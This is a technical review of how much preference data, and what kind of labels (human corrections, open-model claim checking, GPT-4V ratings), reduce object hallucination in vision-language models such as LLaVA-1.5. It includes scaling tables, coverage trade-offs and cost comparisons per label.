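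Li and colleagues conclude that a model learns from preference data only once it has a critical quantity. But they tested this only on MM-Vet and MME, which measure general ability. They published no results across dataset sizes for MMHal-Bench or any other measure of hallucination, so their finding doesn't contradict the early gains in RLHF-V. The first few hundred examples could reduce invented objects even if improving arithmetic or document reading takes tens of thousands.

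VLFeedback spreads its labels over many tasks and three criteria, so each skill gets only a small part of the data. This is a likelier reason for the slow start than a short training run. Three passes over a fifth of VLFeedback in batches of 256 give more than 900 updates, three times as many as the whole RLHF-V run.

### From 600 to 10,900 pairs on LLaVA-1.5

The most useful curve for hallucination comes from Lim, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning with Your Own Voice*. They had the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5 describe COCO photographs and then correct its own descriptions with outside help:

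1. A parser lists the objects, attributes and relations in each description.
2. Two object detectors check whether each object is in the image. If they disagree, two versions of the open model Qwen3-VL, with 30 and 32 billion parameters, take over.
3. The Qwen models check the attributes and relations of the confirmed objects. At every step, a verdict counts only if both checkers agree.
4. LLaVA-1.5 rewrites the description without the errors and then adds details it had left out.
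5. The pipeline checks the new text and sends it back if it still contains an error. After three failed attempts, it discards the example.

The original description becomes the rejected response, and the final rewrite becomes the preferred one. Much larger models find the errors and LLaVA-1.5 mainly supplies the wording, although Lim and colleagues call this self-correction.

They trained LLaVA-1.5 on six amounts of this data. The gain from each step, in points per thousand added pairs, is

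$$g = 1000 \times \frac{h(n_1) - h(n_2)}{n_2 - n_1}$$

where $h(n)$ is the response-level hallucination rate in percent after training on $n$ pairs, and $n_1$ and $n_2$ are two successive sizes. Between 2,600 and 5,200 pairs, for example, the rate fell from 22.6% to 12.2%, so $g = 1000 \times 10.4 / 2600 = 4.0$.

| Pairs | Object HalBench rate | Gain per 1,000 added pairs | AMBER rate | AMBER coverage |
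|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 51.4% | – | 32.5% | 50.5% |
| 600 | 38.6% | 21.3 | 23.2% | 48.3% |
| 1,300 | 28.8% | 14.0 | 18.8% | 46.3% |
| 2,600 | 22.6% | 4.8 | 16.1% | 44.4% |
| 5,200 | 12.2% | 4.0 | 12.6% | 40.8% |
| 8,100 | 10.4% | 0.6 | 11.0% | 38.7% |
| 10,900 | 10.6% | −0.1 | 10.1% | 37.8% |

On average, each of the first 600 pairs reduced hallucination about 34 times as much as each pair added between 5,200 and 8,100. Up to 5,200 pairs, each doubling of the data reduced hallucination by another six to ten points, so each further improvement of that size required twice as many new pairs as the last.

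The curve then nearly flattens, but dataset size may not be the only reason. Lim and colleagues went beyond 5,200 pairs by adding images from GQA, a dataset of questions about photographs, so the mix of images changed at the same point. There was also little hallucination left to remove. The drop from 12.2% to 10.4% is a difference of nine descriptions on a 500-image test, which could be chance.

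Adding examples also increased the number of training updates. Lim and colleagues report training for a single pass in batches of 16, so 600 pairs give 38 updates and 5,200 give 325. Several passes over 600 pairs might therefore produce some of the early gains. None of these three studies reports a fair test, which would vary the number of examples while holding the number of updates fixed.

Lim and colleagues also built a set of 5,200 pairs in which GPT-4V corrected and expanded the descriptions. This set lowered the Object HalBench rate only to 38.4%, about the same as 600 of the self-corrected pairs. It hardly helped on AMBER, where the rate was 31.7%. They attribute this to GPT-4V's text being too unlike what LLaVA-1.5 would write. The source of the wording thus made about a ninefold difference in the number of pairs needed, nearly as large as the ratio in RLHF-V, and neither set used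 human labels.

The curve covers only object hallucinations, and other errors fell much less. On MMHal-Bench, which also tests counts and relations, 5,200 pairs lowered the hallucination rate from 57% to 53%, a drop of about four answers out of 96. For the 13-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5, 4,600 pairs lowered the Object HalBench rate from 50.4% to 11.3%, but the MMHal-Bench rate rose from 54% to 58%.

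### Lower rates from saying less

A model that mentions fewer things has fewer chances to be wrong. Suppose each object mention has the same probability $p$ of being false and the errors are independent. A response with $m$ mentions then contains at least one hallucination with probability

$$R = 1 - (1-p)^m$$

If each object mentioned has an independent $p = 5\%$ chance of being wrong, a response that mentions ten objects has a 40% chance of containing an error, and one that mentions five has a 23% chance. A model that stopped halfway through every description would therefore cut its response-level error rate by almost half without becoming more accurate per object.

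GPT-4V, for example, mentioned 2.1 times as many objects as the RLHF-V model, whose Object HalBench rate was 12.2%. If the RLHF-V model had mentioned as many objects as GPT-4V with the same error rate per object as before, its Object HalBench rate by this formula would have been $1 - (1 - 0.122)^{2.1}$, or 24%. This estimate is probably too high, because errors tend to cluster in the same responses, but it suggests how much short answers can lower the rate.

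The mention-level rate corrects for length, but a model can still lower it by leaving out the small or half-hidden objects it is most likely to get wrong. Coverage falls both when a model writes less and when it skips these objects. In Lim and colleagues' experiment, coverage fell with each increase in data, from 48.3% at 600 pairs to 38.7% at 8,100.

The trade-off between hallucination and coverage also worsened as the dataset grew. On AMBER, the first 600 pairs lowered the hallucination rate by 4.2 points for each point of coverage lost, and the next 700 lowered it by 2.2 points for each point lost. Beyond 2,600 pairs, the ratio was roughly one to one.

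Lim and colleagues also report an F1 score, which combines the accuracy of the objects mentioned with the share of real objects the descriptions include. It fell from 78.1 with 600 pairs to 65.3 with 10,900, even though accuracy improved. If accuracy here is 100% minus the mention-level hallucination rate, the share of real objects included must have dropped from about 70% to about 49%.

The loss is surprising because the pipeline adds missing details to every preferred response. It may occur because the checkers flagged 37.9% of the objects in the original descriptions. Training on so many rejected mentions may teach the model to leave out any object it detects with low confidence, including many that are in the image.

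Lim and colleagues recommend 5,200 pairs as the best balance, but at that size coverage had fallen by about a fifth from its original level. For someone who needs full descriptions, 600 or 1,300 pairs may be better, even with two or three times as many faulty responses on Object HalBench.

A small dataset can also look more efficient than it is if nobody checks coverage. After training on 2,600 of these pairs, LLaVA-1.5 had an AMBER hallucination rate of 16.1%, almost the same as the 16.4% that Han and colleagues measured after training on RLAIF-V's 16,000 instructions. But coverage fell by about six points with the smaller dataset and didn't change with RLAIF-V. The two teams' hallucination rates for the untrained model differ by about four points, so the match is only approximate. Still, RLAIF-V's extra examples may have led to more complete descriptions, which the hallucination rate doesn't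 measure.

Training doesn't always reduce coverage. Qiu and colleagues trained three models on 180,000 pairs from BPO, a dataset whose rejected responses contain errors that a language model inserted or that a vision-language model made when it relied less on the image. Ordinary DPO on this data had very different effects on an older and a newer model of about the same size:

| Model | AMBER rate | AMBER coverage | Object HalBench rate |
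|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5, 7B | 36.4% → 35.7% | 51.0% → 58.4% | 54.7% → 43.3% |
| LLaVA-OneVision, 7B | 70.4% → 59.0% | 74.8% → 66.5% | 41.3% → 34.3% |

After training, LLaVA-1.5 mentioned more objects, and its AMBER hallucination rate hardly changed. LLaVA-OneVision, which had mentioned far more objects before training, became more cautious. The preferred responses may have been more detailed than LLaVA-1.5's usual answers but less detailed than LLaVA-OneVision's, in which case the same data would move the two models in opposite directions. LLaVA-OneVision's AMBER hallucination rate after training is still much higher than LLaVA-1.5's, largely because its descriptions contain much more.

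### Larger datasets and the choice of examples

Other experiments also find diminishing returns, but at different training-set sizes. *When Prompts Override Vision* (2026) studies hallucinations caused by misleading prompts. In its experiments with the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5, the response-level CHAIR rate stops improving as the training set grows, while performance on prompts that presuppose something false begins to level off at around 20,000 examples. Learning to resist a false premise may take more examples than learning to mention fewer doubtful objects.

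The mix of examples also matters. Removing one type of preference pair from that training set mainly hurt results on benchmarks with similar questions, but removing pairs about attributes made results worse on every benchmark. The curve for one mixture of examples is therefore a poor guide to where the curve for another will flatten.

Qiu and colleagues tested much larger sets by removing the easiest pairs from BPO. A pair counted as easy if the preferred response had both a much higher CLIP score for matching the image and a much higher probability under LLaVA-1.5 than the rejected one. After ordinary DPO on all 180,000 pairs, LLaVA-1.5's hallucination rate on Object HalBench was 43.3%. The rate was 39.0% without the easiest tenth, 38.3% without the easiest quarter, and 42.7% without the easiest half. Training on 90,000 pairs therefore worked as well as training on 180,000, and the small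 differences among the four results show no clear trend.

They also split the data into four equal parts by difficulty and trained a separate model on each. When they measured difficulty with CLIP alone, the hardest quarter gave a rate of 41.3%, at least as good as the full dataset, while the easiest gave 52.7%, barely below the untrained model's 54.7%. When they measured difficulty with LLaVA-1.5, the four rates ranged only from 42.3% to 48.3%, and the hardest quarter was not the best, perhaps because it included pairs whose rejected response was correct. Choosing good examples can therefore matter more than having four times as many, but it is less clear how to find them.

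Both of the 2026 curves that extend past a few thousand examples use LLaVA-1.5, a model from 2023, and newer models may need different amounts of data. Qiu and colleagues also reduced hallucination in the newer LLaVA-OneVision, but they trained it only on the full dataset of 180,000 pairs, so their results don't show how many pairs it needed.

### Points gained per thousand examples

Dividing the fall in hallucination by the number of examples gives a simple measure of data efficiency. The hallucination rates below are response-level figures from Object HalBench. The pairs column is calculated as if RLAIF-V used its maximum of two pairs for every instruction.

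| Model | Change in rate | Labeled examples | Points per 1,000 examples | Points per 1,000 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF-V, 13B | 50.5% → 12.2% | 1,400 corrections | 27.4 | 27.4 |
| RLAIF-V, 7B | 54.5% → 10.5% | 16,000 instructions | 2.8 | 1.4 |
| RLAIF-V, 12B | 19.4% → 4.5% | 16,000 instructions | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Silkie, 7B | 40.4% → 27.1% | 82,400 instructions | 0.16 | 0.03 |

By this measure, a human correction reduces hallucination ten times as much as a labeled instruction in the smaller RLAIF-V model and 170 times as much as one in Silkie. These ratios greatly exaggerate the difference. A hallucination rate can't fall below zero, so the measure almost inevitably favors small datasets. Even if RLAIF-V had removed every hallucination from the 7-billion-parameter model, the rate would have fallen by only 3.4 points per thousand instructions.

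In Lim and colleagues' results, the average gain per thousand pairs shrinks as the dataset grows, even with the same model, method and kind of label. It is 21.3 points for the first 600 pairs, 17.4 for 1,300, 7.5 for 5,200 and 3.7 for 10,900. At 1,300 pairs, close to the size of the RLHF-V set, the average gain from these AI-labeled pairs is within a factor of 1.6 of the gain from human corrections. The target models and the versions of Object HalBench differ, so this isn't a direct comparison either, but it makes a tenfold advantage for human labels look doubtful.

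The starting model also affects how far hallucination falls. Hallucination fell a third as much per example in the larger RLAIF-V model as in the smaller one, mostly because the larger model had far less to remove. The relative reductions were similar, at 77% and 81%. When Yu and colleagues applied the RLHF-V corrections and method to the original LLaVA, its hallucination rate fell by only 5.9% in relative terms, compared with 26% for Muffin on MHumanEval.

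RLHF-V's figure also doesn't account for the earlier fine-tuning on VQAv2. On MHumanEval, the corrections alone lowered the rate for all types of error by 9.6 points, or 6.9 points per thousand corrections. RLAIF-V lowered the smaller model's rate by 22.6 points, or 1.4 points per thousand instructions. This makes the gap about fivefold instead of tenfold, and the comparison still favors small sets.

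Silkie's low score partly reflects VLFeedback's broader goals, and it depends heavily on whether the count is of instructions or pairs.

The same number of examples can also involve different amounts of work. The 1,400 corrected responses contain about 3,700 corrected segments, so RLHF-V gained about 10 points per thousand corrections. The model also trained on these responses seven times, or on 9,800 examples counting every pass. Lim and colleagues' model saw each of its 5,200 pairs once, so RLHF-V processed nearly twice as many pairs despite its smaller dataset.

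## Human and AI labels compared on the same data

Two experiments compare human corrections with AI labels while holding the number of examples or the prompts equal, with seemingly conflicting results. Using 1,400 pairs of each kind, Li and colleagues found that human corrections reduced hallucination and GPT-4V's ratings did not. In RLAIF-V, Yu and colleagues used the same prompts for both kinds, and training on an open model's labels left about a third as many faulty descriptions as training on human corrections. The AI labels in the two experiments were very different, and in neither experiment had people corrected the responses of the model being trained.

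### 1,400 pairs of each kind

Li and colleagues trained one copy of Qwen-VL-Chat on RLHF-V's 1,400 human corrections and another on 1,400 randomly chosen VLFeedback prompts. For each VLFeedback prompt, they used the response GPT-4V had rated highest as the preferred response and the one it had rated lowest as the rejected response.

The human corrections improved the model's results on MMHal-Bench but lowered its scores on MM-Vet and on the cognition part of MME, which includes coding and math problems. GPT-4V's pairs raised scores on MM-Vet and the perception part of MME, and barely changed those on MMHal-Bench and MME cognition. Li and colleagues attribute the losses to RLHF-V's narrow scope. This is plausible, since its annotators only fixed factual errors, while VLFeedback covers many more tasks and its responses are also rated for helpfulness.

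The general gains from GPT-4V's pairs may have little to do with its ratings, though. GPT-4V is one of the 12 models in the response pool, and each prompt has responses from at least four of them, so it answered about a third of the prompts. Its responses average 4.70 out of 5 across the three criteria, and no other model averages more than 3.95. GPT-4V therefore probably wrote the preferred response in several hundred of the 1,400 pairs, and training on a much stronger model's answers could by itself raise general scores.

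The MM-Vet gain is also hard to reconcile with Li and colleagues' own results for larger sets, where training on a fifth of VLFeedback did not improve that score. Pairing the best response with the worst may make each example more informative, or the gain may be noise. Training was also very short. At the main experiments' settings (batches of 256 and three passes over the data), 1,400 pairs give about 16 updates, compared with about 300 in the original RLHF-V training.

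The comparison is fair in one respect, because both datasets mostly contain errors from models other than Qwen-VL-Chat. Muffin wrote the responses that the 1,400 corrections fix, and Qwen-VL-Chat was only one of the 12 models that wrote responses for VLFeedback. But the labels differ in purpose as well as in who made them. The result suggests that corrections aimed at hallucination reduce it more than ratings of overall quality do, which might be just as true if a model had made the corrections.

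### The same prompts on LLaVA-1.5

In RLAIF-V, Yu and colleagues trained the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5 separately on three kinds of preference pairs, all using prompts from the public RLHF-V dataset. The first kind used the dataset's human corrections unchanged. For the second, LLaVA-1.5 wrote new responses, and the larger LLaVA-NeXT ranked them by checking their claims. The third kept LLaVA-1.5's rejected responses but replaced the preferred ones with the human-corrected texts.

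| Training pairs | Preferred text | Rejected text | Object HalBench, responses | Object HalBench, mentions | Accuracy on AMBER questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 54.5% | 27.8% | 73.5% |
| Human corrections | other models', corrected by people | other models' | 28.5% | 12.3% | 76.4% |
| Claim-checked samples | LLaVA-1.5's own | LLaVA-1.5's own | 10.1% | 4.7% | 80.1% |
| Mixed | other models', corrected by people | LLaVA-1.5's own | 25.7% | 11.8% | 73.3% |

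On 300 images, 28.5% is about 86 faulty descriptions and 10.1% is about 30, so the gap is too large to be due to chance. The AI labels also did better on AMBER's yes-or-no questions, which cover attributes and relations as well as objects.

Both versions used the same prompts, but the AI-labeled version may have had more pairs, because RLAIF-V keeps up to two per prompt. Object HalBench also counts only invented objects, which claim checking detects best, so it would not measure any advantage that human corrections have on positions, numbers and other errors.

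When Yu and colleagues compared the two methods on equal numbers of examples, the model trained on GPT-4V's ratings had a hallucination rate of 37.9% on Object HalBench, compared with 20.6% for the one trained with claim checking. On AMBER's questions, training on the ratings gave 72.8% accuracy, slightly below the model's accuracy before this training, while claim checking gave 80.5%.

This mostly resolves the apparent conflict with Li and colleagues. In both papers, the model trained on human corrections hallucinated less than the one trained on GPT-4V's ratings of whole responses. The only data that reduced hallucination more than human corrections was claim-checked samples of the target model's own responses, which Li and colleagues didn't test. The ranking is approximate because RLAIF-V tested human corrections and GPT-4V's ratings in separate experiments. Claim checking gave 10.1% in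 one and 20.6% in the other, so the prompts or the amount of data must matter a lot.

### Whose errors the annotators corrected

Yu and colleagues attribute the weak result for human corrections to the source of the responses. Most responses in the public RLHF-V dataset came from Muffin and the original LLaVA, and none came from LLaVA-1.5. If LLaVA-1.5 makes different mistakes, many of the corrections fix errors it would not have made.

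To test this, Yu and colleagues compared the models' average grades on the eight types of question in MMHal-Bench. The correlation between two models' grades is close to 1 if they score high and low on the same types. LLaVA-1.5's grades had a correlation of −0.09 with Muffin's and −0.08 with the original LLaVA's, but 0.81 with OmniLMM's. For example, Muffin did best on questions about absent objects, while LLaVA-1.5 did best on questions about attributes.

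This is weak evidence. With only eight values per model, a correlation of −0.09 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.75 to 0.66. The correlation of 0.81 drops to 0.46 without the attribute questions. Each question type has only 12 questions. Similar average grades also don't show that two models make the same mistakes about the same images.

The original RLHF-V result offers better support. People corrected Muffin's own responses, and its Object HalBench hallucination rate fell by 76% in relative terms, to 12.2%. LLaVA-1.5's rate fell by only 48% with the public dataset, which has about four times as many corrections. Muffin's training also differed in other ways, including the extra fine-tuning on VQAv2 and the dense DPO loss. Still, 12.2% is close to the 10.1% that LLaVA-1.5 reached with AI labels on its own responses, so human corrections may work about as well as AI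 labels when they address the errors of the model being trained.

There is also a mathematical reason to expect other models' errors to teach less. A model computes the probability of each possible next word from a score, and the probabilities are proportional to $e^{a_k}$. When a gradient step lowers the log-probability of one word, the scores change as follows:

$$\Delta a_z = -\eta\,(1-p_z), \qquad \Delta a_k = \eta\,p_k \;\text{ for every other word } k$$

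- $z$ is the word in the rejected response that training makes less likely.
- $a_k$ is the score of word $k$, and $p_k$ is its probability before the step.
- $\eta$ is the size of the step.

The other words gain probability in proportion to what they already had, so the most likely one gains the most. Suppose a dog lies to the left of a couch, and the target model is generating the word after "A dog lies to the". The table uses invented probabilities and $\eta = 1.5$.

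| Next word | Before training | After lowering "front", another model's error | After lowering "right", the model's own error |
|---|---|---|---|
| right (false) | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.36 |
| left (true) | 0.30 | 0.24 | 0.51 |
| front (false) | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.13 |

Lowering the probability of the other model's error makes the target model more confident in its own mistake, while lowering the probability of its own error lets the correct word become the most likely. Yu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing LVLMs with On-Policy Data for Effective Hallucination Mitigation*, derive a similar inequality, under which a training step on off-policy data never narrows the gap between the likeliest hallucinated word and a correct one. The inequality doesn't cover the word in the training example, so a preferred response that contains "left" can still raise that word's probability directly.

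The mixed pairs in RLAIF-V combined human-corrected text with rejected responses from LLaVA-1.5. Compared with the original corrections, they lowered the Object HalBench rate only from 28.5% to 25.7%, a difference of about eight descriptions, and accuracy on AMBER's questions fell. The improvement should have been much larger if the only problem with the original corrections was that they fixed other models' errors. Mixing may have limited the improvement by removing the main advantage of a correction, since the human-corrected text no longer fixes the rejected response beside it and the two differ in style and content throughout. But the result also suggests that the source of the preferred text matters at least as much as the source of the errors.

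### Preferred text the model would write itself

Three other experiments support this. All of them used the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5, and in all of them the rejected responses were its own.

The cleanest comparison is by Yu, Xu and colleagues. After a first round of training, they had the model write five responses to each prompt. A classifier built on the open model Qwen2-VL-7B used a reference answer to estimate how likely each response was to contain a hallucination. They took the least likely response as the preferred one and the most likely as the rejected one. In the off-policy version, they kept the rejected responses but used the reference answers as the preferred ones. More than half of the prompts they collected came from RLHF-V, so many of these reference answers are probably human-corrected text.

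Another comparison, by Lim and colleagues, is between GPT-4V's rewrites and LLaVA-1.5's own. In the remaining one, Yang and colleagues tested DPO on GPT-4V's corrections with and without fine-tuning the model on them first. This fine-tuning makes GPT-4V's wording more familiar to the model. Their full method is called OPA-DPO.

| Experiment | Outside text | Object HalBench with outside text | Object HalBench with the model's own or familiar text |
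|---|---|---|---|
| RLAIF-V | human-corrected responses | 25.7% | 10.1% |
| Qwen2-VL classifier | reference answers | 24.3% | 13.7% |
| Lim and colleagues | GPT-4V's rewrites | 38.4% | 12.2% |
| OPA-DPO | GPT-4V's corrections | 23.0% | 13.0% |

In all four comparisons, the model's hallucination rate before training was between 51% and 56%, and training on familiar text left roughly half as many hallucinations as training on outside text, or fewer. Outside text did worse whether it came from people, datasets or GPT-4V, so we probably can't infer much about human accuracy from the weak results for human corrections.

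The sizes of these gaps are less certain. In Lim and colleagues' experiment, other models helped LLaVA-1.5 find errors and check its rewrites, while GPT-4V had to find the errors itself and then add detail. On the same benchmark, 29.0% of GPT-4V's own descriptions contained invented objects, so some of its rewrites were probably wrong as well as unfamiliar. GPT-4V's small corrections in OPA-DPO gave a much better result than its fuller rewrites (23.0% compared with 38.4%), though the loss functions also differed.

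The extra training may account for some of OPA-DPO's gain, but describing less of each image does not, since coverage on AMBER was 47.9% with the fine-tuning and 48.0% without it. With the fine-tuning, the hallucination rate on Object HalBench was 18.7% after 2,400 examples, compared with 23.0% after 4,800 examples without it.

Both teams also measured how likely the model was to write the corrected text. Lim and colleagues used the difference in average log-probability per token:

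$$M = \frac{1}{L_c}\log \pi(y_c \mid x) - \frac{1}{L_o}\log \pi(y_o \mid x)$$

Here $y_c$ is the corrected response, $y_o$ the original one, $L_c$ and $L_o$ their lengths in tokens, and $\pi$ the probability under the target model. Across 200 faulty descriptions, $M$ was close to zero for the model's own rewrites and clearly negative for GPT-4V's. After training on its own rewrites, $M$ became positive, so the model had learned to prefer them, but after training on GPT-4V's rewrites, most values were still negative.

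Yang and colleagues similarly found that ordinary DPO hardly changed the probability of 200 responses that GPT-4V had revised heavily. Measured by average KL divergence, it also moved the model's predictions only about a tenth as far from the starting model as fine-tuning followed by DPO did. This fits their argument that DPO can hardly learn such responses. But ordinary DPO lowered the hallucination rate on Object HalBench from 55.7% to 23.0%, so the model learned a good deal from its training pairs, perhaps mostly which of its own statements to avoid.

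Training on a model's own responses is not required to reduce its hallucination, and does not always reduce it. Pairs made from OmniLMM's responses also reduced hallucination in other models. Sun and colleagues ranked their own model's responses, though the preferred response could still contain errors, and training on these rankings did not reduce the model's hallucination rate on MMHal-Bench.

Such errors can raise hallucination rates. In the experiment with the Qwen2-VL classifier, the usual procedure dropped every prompt for which the five responses were all faulty or all clean. Keeping those prompts nearly doubled the data, but the Object HalBench rate rose from 13.7% to 19.0% and the MMHal-Bench rate from 34% to 65%. That 65% is slightly worse than the untrained model's 61% and much worse than the 48% with reference answers. So accurate text in an unfamiliar style can be better than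 familiar text that is often wrong, and careful human labels could still help in such cases.

### Why imitation gives different results

A developer could also skip the comparisons and train the model to imitate a stronger model. When the RLHF-V model was trained to imitate 1,200 of GPT-4V's long descriptions, its object error rate on MHumanEval rose from 21.9% to 45.2%.

Part of this rise occurred because the model mentioned 1.8 times as many objects. If each mention had been as reliable as before and the errors independent, the rate would have risen to $1 - (1 - 0.219)^{1.8}$, or 36%. The remaining nine points suggest that the model also became less accurate per mention.

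Training a smaller model to imitate GPT-4V's descriptions raises the probability of every word in them, including details the smaller model can't make out. Unlike a preference pair, it doesn't show which of the model's usual statements are false. If both responses in a pair are the model's own, the preferred one also rarely contains more detail than the model would normally give.

Imitating GPT-4V can improve a model's general answers without making it more reliable. Li and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen-VL-Chat on GPT-4V's answers in VLFeedback, and its MM-Vet score rose by five points, slightly more than with DPO on the full dataset. But its scores fell on MathVista and MMMU, two tests of reasoning about images, while DPO raised both.

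Imitation does not always increase hallucination. The fine-tuning step in OPA-DPO is also imitation, and on its own it reduced LLaVA-1.5's AMBER hallucination rate by about a third, while coverage rose slightly, from 51.6% to 52.8%. The model was trained on GPT-4V's light corrections of its own responses and on preferred responses from RLAIF-V's data, most of which were probably within its abilities. Imitation seems to increase hallucination mainly when the descriptions are too detailed for the model.

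### Adding human corrections to AI labels

Human and AI labels can also be combined. When Yu and colleagues added RLHF-V's human corrections to RLAIF-V's AI-labeled pairs, an even larger share of Object HalBench descriptions had no invented objects. They conclude that the two kinds of feedback complement each other.

This result is compatible with the harm from human-corrected text in the mixed pairs, because that text replaced LLaVA-1.5's own preferred responses. Here the corrections were added as separate pairs, each containing a corrected text and the response it corrected, so the training data still included all the comparisons between the model's own responses.

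The human labels themselves may not have caused the improvement. Yu and colleagues saw a similar benefit from adding HA-DPO, a dataset of image descriptions corrected by GPT-4. Adding any dataset also brings new examples and possibly more training, and they did not test adding the same number of extra claim-checked pairs instead. The experiment shows that the human corrections are still useful alongside AI labels, but it doesn't show that they contribute anything a labeler model couldn't.

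### The missing comparison

No published study appears to have collected new human corrections of a target model's own responses and compared them with AI labels for the same responses. The original RLHF-V study trained Muffin on human corrections of Muffin's own responses, but it had no AI labels for those responses. RLAIF-V had AI labels for LLaVA-1.5's own responses, but its human corrections were of other models' responses.

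OPA-DPO offers a partial substitute, with GPT-4V in place of the human annotator. In Yang and colleagues' tests on Object HalBench, its hallucination rate was 13.0%, compared with 16.0% for RLAIF-V. When Yu, Xu and colleagues retested both models, the rates were almost equal, at 14.0% and 14.7%. OPA-DPO's coverage on AMBER was below RLAIF-V's 50.4% in both sets of tests, at 47.9% and 45.5%. On MMHal-Bench, 45% of OPA-DPO's answers contained a hallucination, compared with 38% of RLAIF-V's.

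OPA-DPO used 4,800 examples and RLAIF-V used 16,000, a difference that reflects both the value of corrections and the greater information OPA-DPO got from each example. Yang and colleagues took their examples from RLAIF-V's dataset and also trained on its preferred responses, so each example already included the result of RLAIF-V's claim checking. Their loss also compares every preferred response under the original image and a partly masked one.

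New human corrections would not automatically be on-policy either. The onPanda study measured this with perplexity, which is low when a model finds a text predictable:

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\Big(-\frac{1}{L}\sum_{i=1}^{L} \log p(y_i \mid x, y_{<i})\Big)$$

where $L$ is the number of tokens and $p$ is the probability the model gives to each one. Yang and colleagues computed it for the annotators' finished texts under Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, the model that had written the first drafts.

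| Text | Perplexity | Change from the model's usual text |
|---|---|---|
| New samples from the model | 1.171 | – |
| Best of four samples, chosen by a person | 1.161 | −0.8% |
| Token-level correction | 1.181 | +0.9% |
| Manual post-editing | 1.596 | +36.3% |

Post-editing a whole description by hand produces text that is much less likely under the model, even though the model wrote the first draft. With token-level correction, where the model rewrites what follows each fix, the difference from new samples is within normal variation. Quality didn't seem to suffer, as human judges preferred these texts to the post-edited ones in 54.8% of pairs. The study is small, and the annotators could change more than factual errors, so RLHF-V's small corrections may stay closer to the original model's style than the post-edited texts did.

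This makes token-level correction a good candidate for the human side of the missing experiment. A fair test would have people and a labeler model correct the same responses from one target model in the same format, with claim-checked rankings of new samples as a third set. All three sets would need the same number of pairs, and training would need to use the same loss. People would then have to count every type of error in the results, because the object benchmarks hardly test counts and positions, where labeler models are weakest.

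Some of the human data already exists. Yang and colleagues have released 6,839 training sessions, mostly in Chinese, in which annotators corrected responses by step-1o-turbo, a 32-billion-parameter model. Using these corrections to train any other model would have the same weakness as using RLHF-V's corrections to train LLaVA-1.5, because the corrected responses would not be the trained model's own.

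## Human and AI labels compared at equal cost

For $1,000, a developer could buy about 1,200 human corrections or have an open model check the responses to about 20,000 instructions. No published study appears to have compared hallucination in vision-language models trained on human labels and on AI labels of equal cost. The closest trials are on text, and cheap AI labels produced better results in most of them. Whether this holds for images depends largely on which errors the labeler model misses, because buying more of its labels doesn't fix those.

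### The equal-budget test

A budget buys the following number of labels:

$$n = \frac{B - F}{c}$$

- $B$ is the budget.
- $F$ is the fixed cost, such as writing guidelines or preparing a model.
- $c$ is the price of one label.

If $h(n)$ is the hallucination rate after training on $n$ labels of one kind, AI labels win when

$$h_{\text{AI}}\Big(\frac{B - F_{\text{AI}}}{c_{\text{AI}}}\Big) < h_{\text{human}}\Big(\frac{B - F_{\text{human}}}{c_{\text{human}}}\Big)$$

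A lower price only increases $n$, so it helps only while more labels still reduce hallucination. A simple curve shows why this matters:

$$h(n) = f + (h_0 - f)\,e^{-n/s}$$

$h_0$ is the rate before training, $f$ is the floor that remains however many labels the developer buys, and $s$ sets how quickly the rate approaches that floor. Suppose a model starts at 50%. Human corrections cost 83 cents each, with a floor of 10% and $s = 500$. AI labels cost 5 cents each, with a floor of 20% and $s = 4{,}000$. The floors and values of $s$ are invented, and the example leaves out fixed costs.

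| Budget | Corrections | Rate after training | AI labels | Rate after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $200 | 240 | 34.8% | 4,000 | 31.0% |
| $500 | 600 | 22.0% | 10,000 | 22.5% |
| $1,000 | 1,200 | 13.6% | 20,000 | 20.2% |

In this example, AI labels work better at budgets up to about $475, and human corrections work better above that. If both had a floor of 10%, AI labels would work better at every budget.

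The floor depends mainly on the labeler's systematic mistakes, which a set of 20,000 labels will teach as well as a set of 2,000.

### What $1,000 buys

The table below uses the prices estimated earlier and assumes five minutes per correction and a wage of $10 an hour. The open model's fixed cost is the 14 GPU-hours of preparation.

| Kind of label | Price | Labels for $1,000 | Closest result on Object HalBench |
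|---|---|---|---|
| Human corrections | 83 cents | 1,200 | 50.5% → 12.2% with 1,400 |
| Human rankings | 30 cents | 3,300 | 54.7% → 58.3% with 10,000 |
| Open-model claim checking, $2 per GPU-hour | 4.8 cents | 20,300 | 54.5% → 10.5% with 16,000 |
| Open-model claim checking, $1.50 per GPU-hour | 3.6 cents | 27,200 | same |
| GPT-4V ratings, published price | 0.4 cents | 250,000 | 40.4% → 27.1% with 82,400 |
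| GPT-4V ratings, more likely price | 2.2 cents | 45,500 | same |

The results come from different target models, so we can't use them alone to decide which labels to buy. They do show that the number of labels is a poor predictor of how much the labels help. The 3,300 rankings would probably help less than the 1,200 corrections, since three times as many rankings didn't lower this rate at all. Corrections and claim checking produced the two lowest rates, which are close to each other, and both datasets cost roughly $1,000.

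The estimate of 1,200 corrections includes only annotators' pay. In the middle case estimated earlier, which adds the cost of review, rejected work and $400 for guidelines and training, $1,000 buys about 460 usable corrections, a third of the original RLHF-V set. A team that can reuse old guidelines gets about 770.

Training costs mostly affect the largest datasets. If the budget must also cover one training run at Silkie's cost per instruction, it buys about 85,000 GPT-4V-rated instructions at the published price instead of 250,000. The number of instructions checked by an open model drops only to about 18,000, and the number of corrections hardly changes.

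### Break-even correction times

GPT-4V's labels for all of VLFeedback cost $330 at the published price. For the same money, annotators would have to make RLHF-V's 1,400 corrections at 24 cents each, or in 1.4 minutes at $10 an hour. In general, the break-even time in minutes is

$$t^* = \frac{60\,C_{\text{AI}}}{w\,n}$$

where $C_{\text{AI}}$ is the total cost of the AI-labeled set, $w$ is the hourly wage and $n$ is the number of corrections.

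If the published price is right, VLFeedback's labels were probably cheaper than RLHF-V's, because the break-even time of 1.4 minutes per correction is shorter than even the fast case estimated earlier. At the more likely price of 2.2 cents, VLFeedback's labels cost about $1,800, and the break-even time rises to 7.8 minutes. The uncertainty about GPT-4V's price therefore matters as much as the uncertainty about the annotators' speed.

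Wages also vary widely. The review service that Cui and colleagues used charged the equivalent of about $4 an hour. In *Can Humans Dream of Electric Sheep?*, Mickus, Savelli and colleagues (2026) paid the annotators of the SHEEP dataset, mostly university students, about €15 (roughly $17) an hour.

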